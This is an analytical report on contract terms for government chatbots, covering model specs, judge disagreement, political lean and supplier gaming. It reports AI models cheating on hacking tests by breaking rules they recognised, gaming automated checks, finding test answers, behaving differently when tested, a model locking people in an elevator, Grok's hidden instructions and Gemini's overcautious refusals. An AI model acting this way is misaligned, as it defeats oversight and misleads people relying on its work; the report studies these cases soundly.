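*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages of Anthropic's Constitutional AI, one of the best-known methods of training a model on written rules. In the first stage, a model answers a set of requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer under a rule picked at random from a list, and the model rewrites the answer. Further training makes answers like the rewritten ones more likely. In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers, again under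 a random rule, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. If the model interprets "fairly" in a rule as giving each side equal space in one comparison, and as giving each side space in proportion to its evidence in the next, it will be trained toward conflicting kinds of answers.

He and colleagues show that a model's interpretation of a rule can change its decision even when the rule stays the same. They told GPT-4 to operate an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. During a lockdown for a deadly virus, a couple who seemed unaware of it insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in the elevator. When told that some time had passed, it let them out because keeping them there might do more harm.

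### When rules conflict

A model specification is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how well such documents settle hard cases. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, paired them at random, and had models write requests that bring the two values into conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, with no caveats. A model has to choose between doing the task as asked and giving good business advice. The researchers then added harder versions in which the user clearly favored one side, bringing the total to more than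 410,000 requests.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Claude 4 Opus then rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it). Of 300,000 distinct requests, at least two models differed significantly on over 220,000, and most models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

Models from different companies follow different guidelines, so some differences between them are unsurprising. The results for five OpenAI models are more informative because all five are supposed to follow the Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given the whole Model Spec and judged whether each answer complied, and the majority verdict was used.

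| Requests, 1,000 from each group | All five answers comply | None of the five complies |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

If five models give very different answers and all of them break the rules, the rules may conflict so that no response can satisfy them all. Zhang and colleagues found such conflicts when they read individual cases. The Spec required models to assume that users mean well and also to avoid giving dangerous help, so with a risky request that might be legitimate research, a model would break one rule by answering and the other by refusing. But models from one company may also all break the rules because they share a fault in their training. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the 76% doesn't estimate how often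 models comply in an ordinary office.

Two of their cases involve the same ideas as the federal principles. In the first, a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One OpenAI model stressed fairness and another the market, and both answers broke the Spec's rule to "assume an objective point of view". The researchers comment that such a question may have no truly neutral answer. In the second, all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The refusals fit the Spec's rules on accuracy but violate its instruction to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The Energy Department's clause contains much the same conflict, so its drafters weren't unusually careless.

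Rules written by the public can conflict too. A paper by He and colleagues describes an exercise in which Anthropic and a partner organization asked about 1,000 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations. Another was that nobody should train AI with DEI principles. Some people would support both, but a model choosing between two answers about hiring might not be able to follow both. The organizers filtered out many of the conflicts, but some remained.

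### Judges who read the same rule differently

The three judges in the stress test often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48% of the answers, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each objected to about 36%. Any two judges agreed in 68% to 77% of cases. On the requests that divided the OpenAI models most, all five models failed to comply in 9.7% of cases if a majority of judges decided, but in 49.4% if one objection was enough. A contract that names three judges but doesn't say how to count their votes would therefore leave many verdicts unsettled.

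In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model wrote one. The judge model o3 accepted it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. A vendor and an agency could have the same disagreement about "truthful", since the executive order doesn't address answers that mislead only by omission.

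*BMMS* (2026), a study of how to measure compliance with written policies, repeated the exercise with other judges. Depending on the judge, GPT-4o broke firm rules in OpenAI's specification on 9, 14 or 17 of 40 test requests. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and two of the judges found that Anthropic's Haiku model never broke Anthropic's firm rules. Judges can therefore agree that one model follows its rules even if they disagree about how often another model breaks them.

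*BMMS* also found that the researchers' method sometimes dropped exceptions when it turned rules into tests. One prohibition lost its final clause, which exempted cases where obeying it would enable a worse harm. A rule on instructions from other AI agents lost the statement that the model doesn't have to follow them. Both changes made models look less compliant than they were. GSA's March draft similarly copied the order's principles but left out the exception for judgments that a user asks for. An agency that turns a clause into a test should check the test against the full clause.

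### Whether better drafting helps

He et al. tried to measure and reduce this kind of disagreement. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution and asked five open-weight models to judge whether the answers in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two, including one that requires recognizing a right to equality and fair treatment, at least one dissented in more than 85%. But unanimity is a demanding standard. If each of five judges independently departed from the usual reading only 15% of the time, at least one would do so in 56% of cases.

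The researchers then told the judges how to read the rules, using 12 instructions based on maxims that courts use, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. For the five most disputed rules, the judges disagreed the most, or nearly the most, without an instruction. This suggests that a contract could reduce disputes by specifying how to interpret its terms. The right instruction depends on the rule, though, and only a few of the 12 helped with a rule about wanting only "humanity's benefit".

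Rewording the rules reduced disagreement much more. A model proposed small edits, and the researchers kept those that brought the verdicts from the 12 ways of reading the rules closer together. They scored disagreement from 0, when every reading gives the same verdict, to 1, and checked the results on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original duty | Revised duty | Disagreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
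| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and similar rights | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |

Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But the revised rules require less. A strict reader could fail an answer about pruning roses under the original rule because it does nothing to oppose torture, but nobody would fail it under the revision. Similarly, judges would agree much more about whether an answer follows "Do not endorse a political party" than about whether it follows "be neutral", but the food-assistance summary would comply with the first rule even though it is split unevenly, four sentences to nine. He et al. acknowledge that making judges more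 consistent doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

Adding detail avoids some of this loss. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) compared short definitions of harmful content with long ones that included exclusions. Under the long definitions, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still disagreed 191 times. The researchers checked a sample by hand and found that most cases were truly ambiguous. The models cited real but different provisions of the document, and a person could choose between them only by first deciding how suspicious to be of the user.

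When GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, disagreed with Opus, it had flagged too much 93% of the time, often because it matched a harmful keyword and ignored the exclusion that followed. For example, it treated discussion of stereotypes as hate speech. Long terms are therefore of limited use if the vendor checks compliance with the cheapest model available.

Even clear rules leave open how to combine them. Suppose a vendor's rules call for accuracy, balance and brevity. One answer is more accurate, and the other is shorter and better balanced. If each rule gets one vote, the shorter answer wins, but if accuracy ranks first, the more accurate answer wins. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) compares such procedures and treats disagreement between them as a measure of how much the written rules leave out. The executive order has only two principles and doesn't rank them,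 so a vote between them could end in a tie.

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) proposes a consistency check for judge models. If a judge reports a breach of one rule, it should also report a breach of the whole set of rules. If it reports no breach but marks one rule as uncertain, it should mark the set as uncertain. An agency could run this check before naming a judge in a contract. The check would catch contradictory verdicts, but a consistent judge could still apply "neutral" in a way that one party rejects.

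The strongest evidence in favor of written rules comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), which tested models on questions about how an AI system should behave, with answers based on a constitution. A Qwen3.6 model given the constitution matched the set answer on 98.3% of 240 questions, which shows that a document can settle nearly all the questions its writers have in mind. But the model scored 94.2% without the constitution, so most of the answers were fairly obvious. The requests in the stress test were harder because the researchers looked for cases where good principles conflict, as they often do in political questions.

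### Truthfulness training and political lean

A vendor who has made both principles clear may still find that training for one affects the other. The study usually cited as evidence is *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024), which examined reward models. These models score answers so that training can make high-scoring ones more common.

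In one experiment, researchers trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets of facts and three sizes of an open model called Pythia. Each of the 12 reward models scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on labor unions, but on taxes and the death penalty the models preferred the right-leaning statements.

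Political content made up at most about 2% of any dataset, and the lean remained after the researchers removed what they found. They also considered whether false and right-leaning statements shared a habit of style, such as using "not" more often. They tested this by training a very simple model that uses only short runs of words. It showed a similar lean on one dataset, which GPT-4 and Gemini had written, but no clear match on the other three.

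A political lean isn't necessarily an error, since accurate answers sometimes favor one side. But many of the statements express values, and learning scientific facts shouldn't affect a model's view on whether unions deserve more power.

Fulay and colleagues leave open whether optimizing for truth produces more political bias than optimizing for something else, so the study doesn't establish that truthfulness caused the lean. If the Pythia models already leaned left, training them to score almost anything might have revealed it. Later work gives this explanation some support. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) measured the probability that ten models assigned to political parties' texts in 37 languages. The probability was lower for texts from far-right and nationalist parties than for those from social democrats. Results before and after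 training to follow instructions were highly correlated, which suggests that the difference comes from pre-training.

A text can be surprising to a model without conflicting with the model's political positions, perhaps because the party uses unusual vocabulary. But *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that models' political positions closely track their training data. It left the connection between political positions and factual accuracy to later research. Fulay and colleagues cite evidence in the other direction from a 2023 study by Santurkar and co-authors, in which models leaned further right after pre-training and moved left with later training.

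*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) goes further and argues that any model trained to meet the usual goals of alignment will lean left. That claim is too strong, because American readers judged Google's and DeepSeek's models to be neutral on average, and the models trained to be truthful leaned right on some topics.

An agency can't use the 2024 experiment to estimate how large the effect would be in a current chatbot. The experiment tested reward models, not finished assistants, and the largest Pythia model had 6.9 billion weights, which is very small by today's standards. The result is still a reason for a vendor to rerun its neutrality test whenever it trains a model for accuracy. The contract should specify which principle takes priority if the neutrality score falls.

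### Side effects of a narrow fix

Correcting a slant on one topic can create a slant on another. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models on a single political topic and found that the models' positions on unrelated topics shifted too. In four models, they found some units in the network that affect positions on many political topics and others that affect only one. Suppressing the units that affect many topics during fine-tuning reduced the spillover by 20% on average while preserving the intended change.

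Training can have side effects outside politics. In a 2025 experiment, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave hostile or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

A vendor that retrains its model to write fairer summaries of work requirements might therefore unintentionally change the model's answers on gun control. The employee who complained about the summaries would see only the improvement. To find the damage, someone has to test topics that nobody meant to change, and a clause that requires the vendor to correct a reported problem won't necessarily make it run those tests.

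### Passing a check without doing the task

The theorems on proxies don't predict how often a system will raise its score while missing the purpose. Tests on agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, give some evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests of hacking ability. It counted any action that was outside the permitted scope or explicitly prohibited by the rules as cheating, and it didn't prompt any model to cheat. Another model read the full record of each attempt but may have missed some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. All five models it tested cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when the institute asked the models about the cheating afterward, they called it wrong less than half the time.

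Some of the models broke rules they understood, so clearer drafting wouldn't have fixed the problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them anyway. Claude Mythos Preview also recognized the rules but made exceptions for itself.

A chatbot answering one question about food assistance has far fewer shortcuts available than a model taking a hacking test. The risk of shortcuts grows when an agent does a longer task that is checked automatically. Suppose an agency tells an agent to prepare a briefing, and a program rejects any draft that doesn't give each side the same number of sentences. The agent could pass by splitting the four sentences for work requirements into nine short ones to match the other side's nine.

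Agents can also look up a test's answers. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test with information it wasn't supposed to have. This complicates the advice to test a chatbot with the same search tools employees will use. Anthropic's paired-prompt test is public, so a chatbot with web access could find the questions while taking it. An agency running the test would have to block those pages or write new questions.

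Writing new questions helps less if the vendor has trained its model for that type of test. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) created 3,240 new pairs of prompts using the categories and kinds of task in Anthropic's test, then trained a small Llama model on labeled answers from strongly progressive to strongly conservative viewpoints. Adding the label "UNBIASED" later was meant to draw out more even-handed answers than the model had seen in training. A developer could use this method honestly to improve its product, or could add the label only for the agency's test. Models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

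### What OpenAI changed in its own rules

Developers have been choosing between detailed rules and broad principles for longer than government buyers have. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values: serving what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. It also retired most of the detailed guidance on style, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports.

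OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that as its models become smarter and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment where their instructions run out. This is the usual problem of incomplete contracts, and OpenAI's solution resembles the implied terms that keep a human worker from knocking over the vase. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the Spec criticizes models that follow instructions only literally, but also a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces that person's judgment with its own.

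Mowshowitz compared the versions before and after the revision and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. The firmest limits stayed the same, as did the basic order of authority among OpenAI, the developers who build applications, and users. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the other rules are still defaults that developers and users can change. One of the stronger defaults is to approach questions objectively. The model may take a side if someone explicitly asks, but not because it guesses that the user wants it to. Because OpenAI kept its rule on objectivity while dropping rules about style, the revision is only weak evidence that detailed terms on neutrality are a mistake. The company also concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document.

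OpenAI can rely on judgment because it can inspect the model, retrain it and revise the Spec when the results are bad. An agency can't do any of these things, so it needs terms it can enforce against the vendor. If a contract only required compliance with the Model Spec, the agency in the food-assistance dispute would have to prove that the chatbot had failed to approach a question objectively, which is no easier than proving that it wasn't neutral.

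The Spec also changes often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on August 18, ten weeks earlier, which clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits. Both changes affect truthfulness. If a contract cites the Spec without a date, OpenAI can change the vendor's duty by revising the Spec, but if it cites a dated version, it may soon hold the vendor to rules that OpenAI no longer trains its models to follow.

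An agency that wants more detail can still supply it through the system prompt, since the Spec lets developers direct the model within OpenAI's limits. The prompt could define fair treatment and include a good summary of the food-assistance debate as an example. The choice of examples matters. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the Spec have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Officials won't find much help in writing better ones. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on writing model specifications and lists eight open problems.

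## Observed cases: what suppliers did under hard-to-verify terms

Governments bought hard-to-define services, such as job training and health care, for decades before they bought chatbots. Researchers have measured how some suppliers responded to the contract terms.

### Meeting the measure

The US Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 paid local agencies to train disadvantaged workers, aiming to raise their skills and later earnings. Nobody can observe how much a course raises someone's earnings, because nobody knows what they would have earned without it. The program therefore gave awards to agencies whose trainees had a high employment rate on the day they formally left.

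The agencies had some choice about that day, because they could wait up to 90 days after training ended before recording a trainee's exit. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that agencies tended to record exits promptly for trainees who had jobs and to delay them for unemployed trainees in case they found work. This raised the measured employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3% without any extra training.

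The end of the program year gave agencies another choice. An agency won its award if its employment rate for the year reached a fixed standard, S. If N people had already left and Nₑ of them had jobs, the agency could record the exit of

Nₑ/S − N

unemployed trainees and still reach the standard. Suppose the standard was 60% and 65 of the first 100 people had jobs. The agency could record eight unemployed trainees and hold the others over to the next year. If only 55 had jobs, the agency had already lost the award, so it did best to record all the unemployed trainees at once and start the new year without them. Courty and Marschke found this pattern in the records. Agencies that were far above or far below the standard recorded unemployed trainees sooner than agencies close to it.

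The gaming affected the training as well as the figures. The agencies cut courses short in June, the last month of the program year. Training raised earnings less for people who took it in June, and less at agencies that used these timing strategies more. The gaming therefore used up time and money meant for training, a loss the government could not have corrected by discounting the figures.

In the early 1990s, the Labor Department began to measure employment three months after people left the program, and it dropped a cost measure that seemed to discourage longer courses. There is some evidence that agencies then paid for quick fixes, such as transportation allowances, that kept people in work until the new measurement date. Courty describes the program's history as a loop in which the federal agency sets a measure, local managers learn to game it, and the federal agency rewrites it.

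Critics also expected agencies to pick applicants who would have found work anyway, and the evidence on this is mixed. Barnow and Smith (2004), in *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs*, conclude that the incentives did encourage such selection and didn't make training more effective on average. But many of the differences between participants and non-participants arose at stages that caseworkers couldn't control. In Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers preferred applicants with weak job prospects, although this lowered their scores. An LLM vendor's reviewers may likewise do the job properly despite a bad incentive.

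Koning and Heinrich (2013) report that such contracts often both raise measured performance and distort behavior, and that some governments have returned to fixed payments or taken the work in-house. An LLM vendor has much the same freedom as the training agencies had if it can choose when to run a neutrality test and which version of its model to test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet an exact legal limit on nitrogen oxides, rather than a contract term. US regulators measured these emissions while a car ran on rollers in a laboratory. Volkswagen installed software that detected a test from signals such as steering wheel position. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. Nearly half a million cars in the United States had the software when the Environmental Protection Agency announced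 the violation in September 2015, and Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had it.

A precise measure therefore isn't enough if the supplier can tell when the buyer is measuring. A developer that added an "UNBIASED" label only for the agency's test would be doing much the same.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the gap by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment on ordinary roads. The law also banned "defeat devices", which weaken emissions controls outside the test, so Volkswagen couldn't cite its laboratory results in its defense. An agency could copy both ideas by forbidding a vendor to make its model behave differently in tests, and by grading a sample of real conversations.

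This case is famous because the cheating was extreme and outsiders caught it, so it is good evidence of what a supplier can do but not of how often suppliers do it.

### Gaining from what the contract leaves out

Hart and colleagues predicted that private prisons would cut costs too far. Mississippi's private prisons provide some evidence on a related problem. The state paid them a daily fee for each occupied bed, and their staff decided when to write up a prisoner for misconduct, which could delay release. An outsider would struggle to prove later that a write-up was unjustified.

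Anita Mukherjee's 2021 study of Mississippi prisons found that people in private prisons served about 90 extra days, roughly 5% of the average sentence, and were more likely to receive conduct violations. The extra time used up about half of what the state saved by hiring a contractor, and it didn't reduce reoffending. The operators may have wanted to keep their beds full, but poor supervision that led to more misconduct would produce the same pattern. Either way, the state lost those savings and would have struggled to prove a breach of contract.

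Road builders can profit from gaps in a contract before they start work. California's transportation department, Caltrans, publishes an estimate of the materials a highway job needs, and contractors bid a price for each unit. The lowest total wins. The actual quantities almost always turn out differently, and an experienced contractor may predict how. An example in Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2007), in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, works like this:

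| | Estimated quantity | Quantity the contractor expects | Ordinary bid | Skewed bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt (tons) | 25,000 | 30,000 | $25.00 | $26.60 |
| Sidewalk (square yards) | 10,000 | 7,000 | $9.00 | $5.00 |
| Rumble strips | 50 | 50 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Total on the estimates | | | $715,250 | $715,250 |
| Total Caltrans would pay | | | $813,250 | $833,250 |

The two bids look equally cheap, but the skewed one earns the contractor $20,000 more. Caltrans limits this by rejecting heavily skewed bids and renegotiating prices when the actual quantity is far from the estimate.

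Skewed bidding was a fairly small part of the cost. The larger part was what Bajari and colleagues call adaptation costs, the costs of changing a contract beyond the extra work itself, such as haggling, legal disputes and crews standing idle while the two sides agree on a new plan. Contractors who expected to profit from changes would lower their bids by a dollar for each dollar of expected profit. For some kinds of change, bids instead rose by about two dollars for each extra dollar that Caltrans later paid, which suggests that contractors expected those changes to cost them much more than they brought in. The final version, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014), estimates adaptation costs at 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid.

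These figures are more representative than the Volkswagen case because they come from ordinary paving contracts, not a case chosen for its scandal. The contracts also concern facts that are easy to verify, such as the weight of asphalt, yet Caltrans and its contractors still lose around a tenth of the price to the trouble of changing their plans.

The percentage may not apply to LLMs. A vendor can edit a system prompt in minutes and send the change to every customer, so some adjustments should be much cheaper than moving a paving crew. But the effects of retraining are harder to predict than those of adding a layer of gravel to a road, because retraining a model on one political topic can shift its answers on others. A developer may also replace a model several times during one contract, while a finished road stays much as the contractor built it. The haggling could be worse too, since the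 agency and the vendor can't measure neutrality the way they can weigh gravel.

### A hard-to-define service that got better

In 1999 Cambodia hired nongovernmental organizations to manage public health services in some districts. A contract can't fully define good health care, so these contracts set targets for specific maternal and child health services, such as immunization and prenatal care. The government chose the eligible districts at random, so comparisons with other districts are unusually reliable.

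Erik Bloom and co-authors reported in 2006 that the targeted services improved by about half a standard deviation compared with the other districts, a large effect that would move an average district past roughly two thirds of the others. Services without targets changed little, so the contractors don't seem to have improved the targeted services by neglecting the rest. Staff were absent less often, and more clinics were open around the clock.

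This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's exception for tasks that make each other easier. A nurse who comes to work to give vaccinations is also there to treat a fever. Household surveys measured many of the results, so the contractors had less opportunity to choose flattering dates or patients.

Cambodian clinics started from a low level, with many staff often absent, so improvement was easy. A leading chatbot may not have as much room to become more neutral. The trial also covered only a few districts. Still, the government bought better care without defining it, by choosing targets that a clinic could hardly meet without being better run. An agency buying a chatbot would need a target that the chatbot could hardly meet without being neutral. Equal sentence counts don't qualify, because a biased chatbot could produce them.

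### Grok and its changing instructions

No court has ruled on whether an AI model met a neutrality term, so the evidence about AI comes mainly from products whose behavior made the news. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, promotes its chatbot Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", a phrase close to the executive order's wording.

In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had circumvented its review process and made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised stricter checks and began publishing its system prompts.

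In early July, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should not avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. xAI apologized and attributed the posts to an update in code outside the underlying model. It said the update had made Grok echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. The same month, users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. xAI said that when users asked the model for its opinion, the model looked up what xAI or Musk had said so that its answer would agree with theirs.

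Musk also changed Grok openly. On July 10, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead. The *New York Times* reported this exchange and tested how the updates affected Grok's answers to 41 political questions. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A model's owner can therefore change its politics within a day, though not always as intended.

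None of these episodes breached the federal principles, because they all happened before the White House issued the order on July 23, 2025. But suppose an agency had been using the same product under the terms officials wrote later.

| Episode | Neutrality principle in the executive order | GSA's October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction to ignore certain sources | A breach, if the employee's intention counts as xAI's | Depends on how xAI controlled changes to the prompt |
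| Unprompted remarks about South Africa | The same | A stronger case, because a similar failure had already happened |
| Praise for Hitler | A breach by the model, but perhaps not an intentional one by xAI | Depends on how xAI tested the update |
| Searching for Musk's opinions | No intentional slant, though the answers may not be neutral | Depends on how quickly xAI corrected it |

The hidden instruction is the easiest case under the order, because the text favored two named people and users weren't meant to see it. The instruction about "politically incorrect" claims is harder, because xAI had published it by then and could argue that it was "readily accessible to the end user" and fell under the order's exception. Publishing the prompts would have supported that defense, though it also helped the public see what had changed.

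GSA's October clause requires reasonable efforts on accuracy, so an agency applying it would need to know who could edit the prompt and who checked the edits. A company can plausibly call one unauthorized change an accident, but a second within three months suggests that its checks were too weak. xAI's own statement that the review was circumvented would be useful evidence.

xAI still reached federal agreements after these episodes. On July 14, two days after apologizing for the posts about Hitler, it announced a version of Grok for government customers and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received agreements of the same size. In August, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups argued that Grok failed the executive order's standards and asked OMB to stop agencies from using it. In September, GSA announced a deal offering Grok to agencies at 42 cents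 per agency for 18 months.

At that price, a financial penalty tied to the order's value would be tiny. The October clause caps removal costs at a quarter of that value, which would be about 10 cents. Bad publicity and lost future sales could have hurt xAI much more than the penalty for a breach.

Most of these failures occurred in the public version of Grok on X, which can have different instructions from a government version. Few federal AI contracts are public, so outsiders generally can't check what a vendor promised about truthfulness or which version the promise covers. An agency and a vendor may have settled a similar problem without outsiders knowing.

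### Gemini's pictures of people

Google's Gemini produced the inaccurate pictures of popes and Founding Fathers that the White House later cited in support of the order. Image generators had tended to draw mostly white men when users asked for a picture of a chief executive, for example, because they reproduced patterns in their training data. To make Gemini fair, its developers tuned it to show a range of people, which makes sense when a user asks for someone walking a dog.

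In February 2024, users found that Gemini did the same with historical subjects, including German soldiers of the Nazi era. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said the tuning had failed to account for cases that clearly should not show a range of people. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google didn't begin to restore the feature until late August.

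A contract that required only fairness might have rewarded this tuning. If the agency had tested Gemini on requests for dog walkers and chief executives, the results would have looked good, and Google could have cited the tuning as proof of effort. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, the harm came from a quality that such a test would not have measured.

By contrast, a duty of "historical accuracy" would have covered the pictures even if nobody had thought of them when drafting it, and anyone could have proved the breach with a portrait. It is less clear that Google breached the order's ban on intentionally encoding ideological judgments. Google deliberately encoded a preference for variety, but it didn't intend to draw Nazi soldiers of several races. The truth-seeking principle therefore suits this case better than the neutrality principle, even though critics objected to the pictures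 mainly as ideology.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and uses the contract doesn't settle

In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fill this gap by making the model suitable for the agency's work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC was dissatisfied with the solution (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

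The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, it asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two bans.

The parties disagreed mainly about who should decide on lawful military uses, including uses nobody had foreseen. Vague wording was a lesser problem, because a court can often determine whether a use is lawful and the two exceptions were fairly specific.

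The department held that military decisions belong to the government. Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military can't plan confidently around a system if its vendor reserves control over some lawful uses.

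Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions, but argued that it understood how its models fail better than the department did. It didn't consider Claude reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address". If that is right, the word "lawful" also leaves a gap, since a new use can be lawful simply because legislators haven't considered it yet. Anthropic offered to help the department move to another vendor if they couldn't agree.

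Property-rights theory would give control to the party whose investment matters more. Each side could reasonably claim to be that party, because the department knows its operations and Anthropic knows its model. Practical control was also divided. The California court called the usage policy a "purely contractual limit" because Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. But Anthropic decides how to train each new version, and the department would eventually want one.

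Anthropic refused the department's terms on February 26, 2026, a day before the deadline. Both sides acknowledged that the government could have bought from another supplier. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and designated the company a supply chain risk. GSA's draft clause the following month included a license for "any lawful Government purpose". In *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026), Burr & Forman interprets this license as a reaction to the dispute.

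Two courts, applying different statutes, then assessed Anthropic's remaining control differently. On August 27, the California court set aside one designation. It emphasized that Anthropic had no access to models already running in national security systems, and found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism.

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion. Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using models "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).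 An agency that keeps using an old version therefore has only temporary control, because that version becomes less useful as newer ones appear.

In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law doesn't cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If the decision stands, a buyer with this power doesn't need a better contract to get its way on matters the existing one leaves open.

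On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely, but the court had not announced one by late November. The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore remained in force at the start of December 2026, and the two sides still had not agreed on the two disputed uses.

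## Contract designs compared: outcomes, tests, effort, disclosure and exit

The job-training agencies chose their own dates, Volkswagen's software detected when it was being tested, and Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted to decide what their contract left open. An agency that wants even-handed answers from a chatbot can write the promise in several ways, each of which leaves a different decision to a different party. In the five sample clauses below, "contested policy" means questions on which people disagree mainly about values, such as whether to require work for food assistance.

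1. Outcome warranty: "The model's answers on contested policy will be even-handed."
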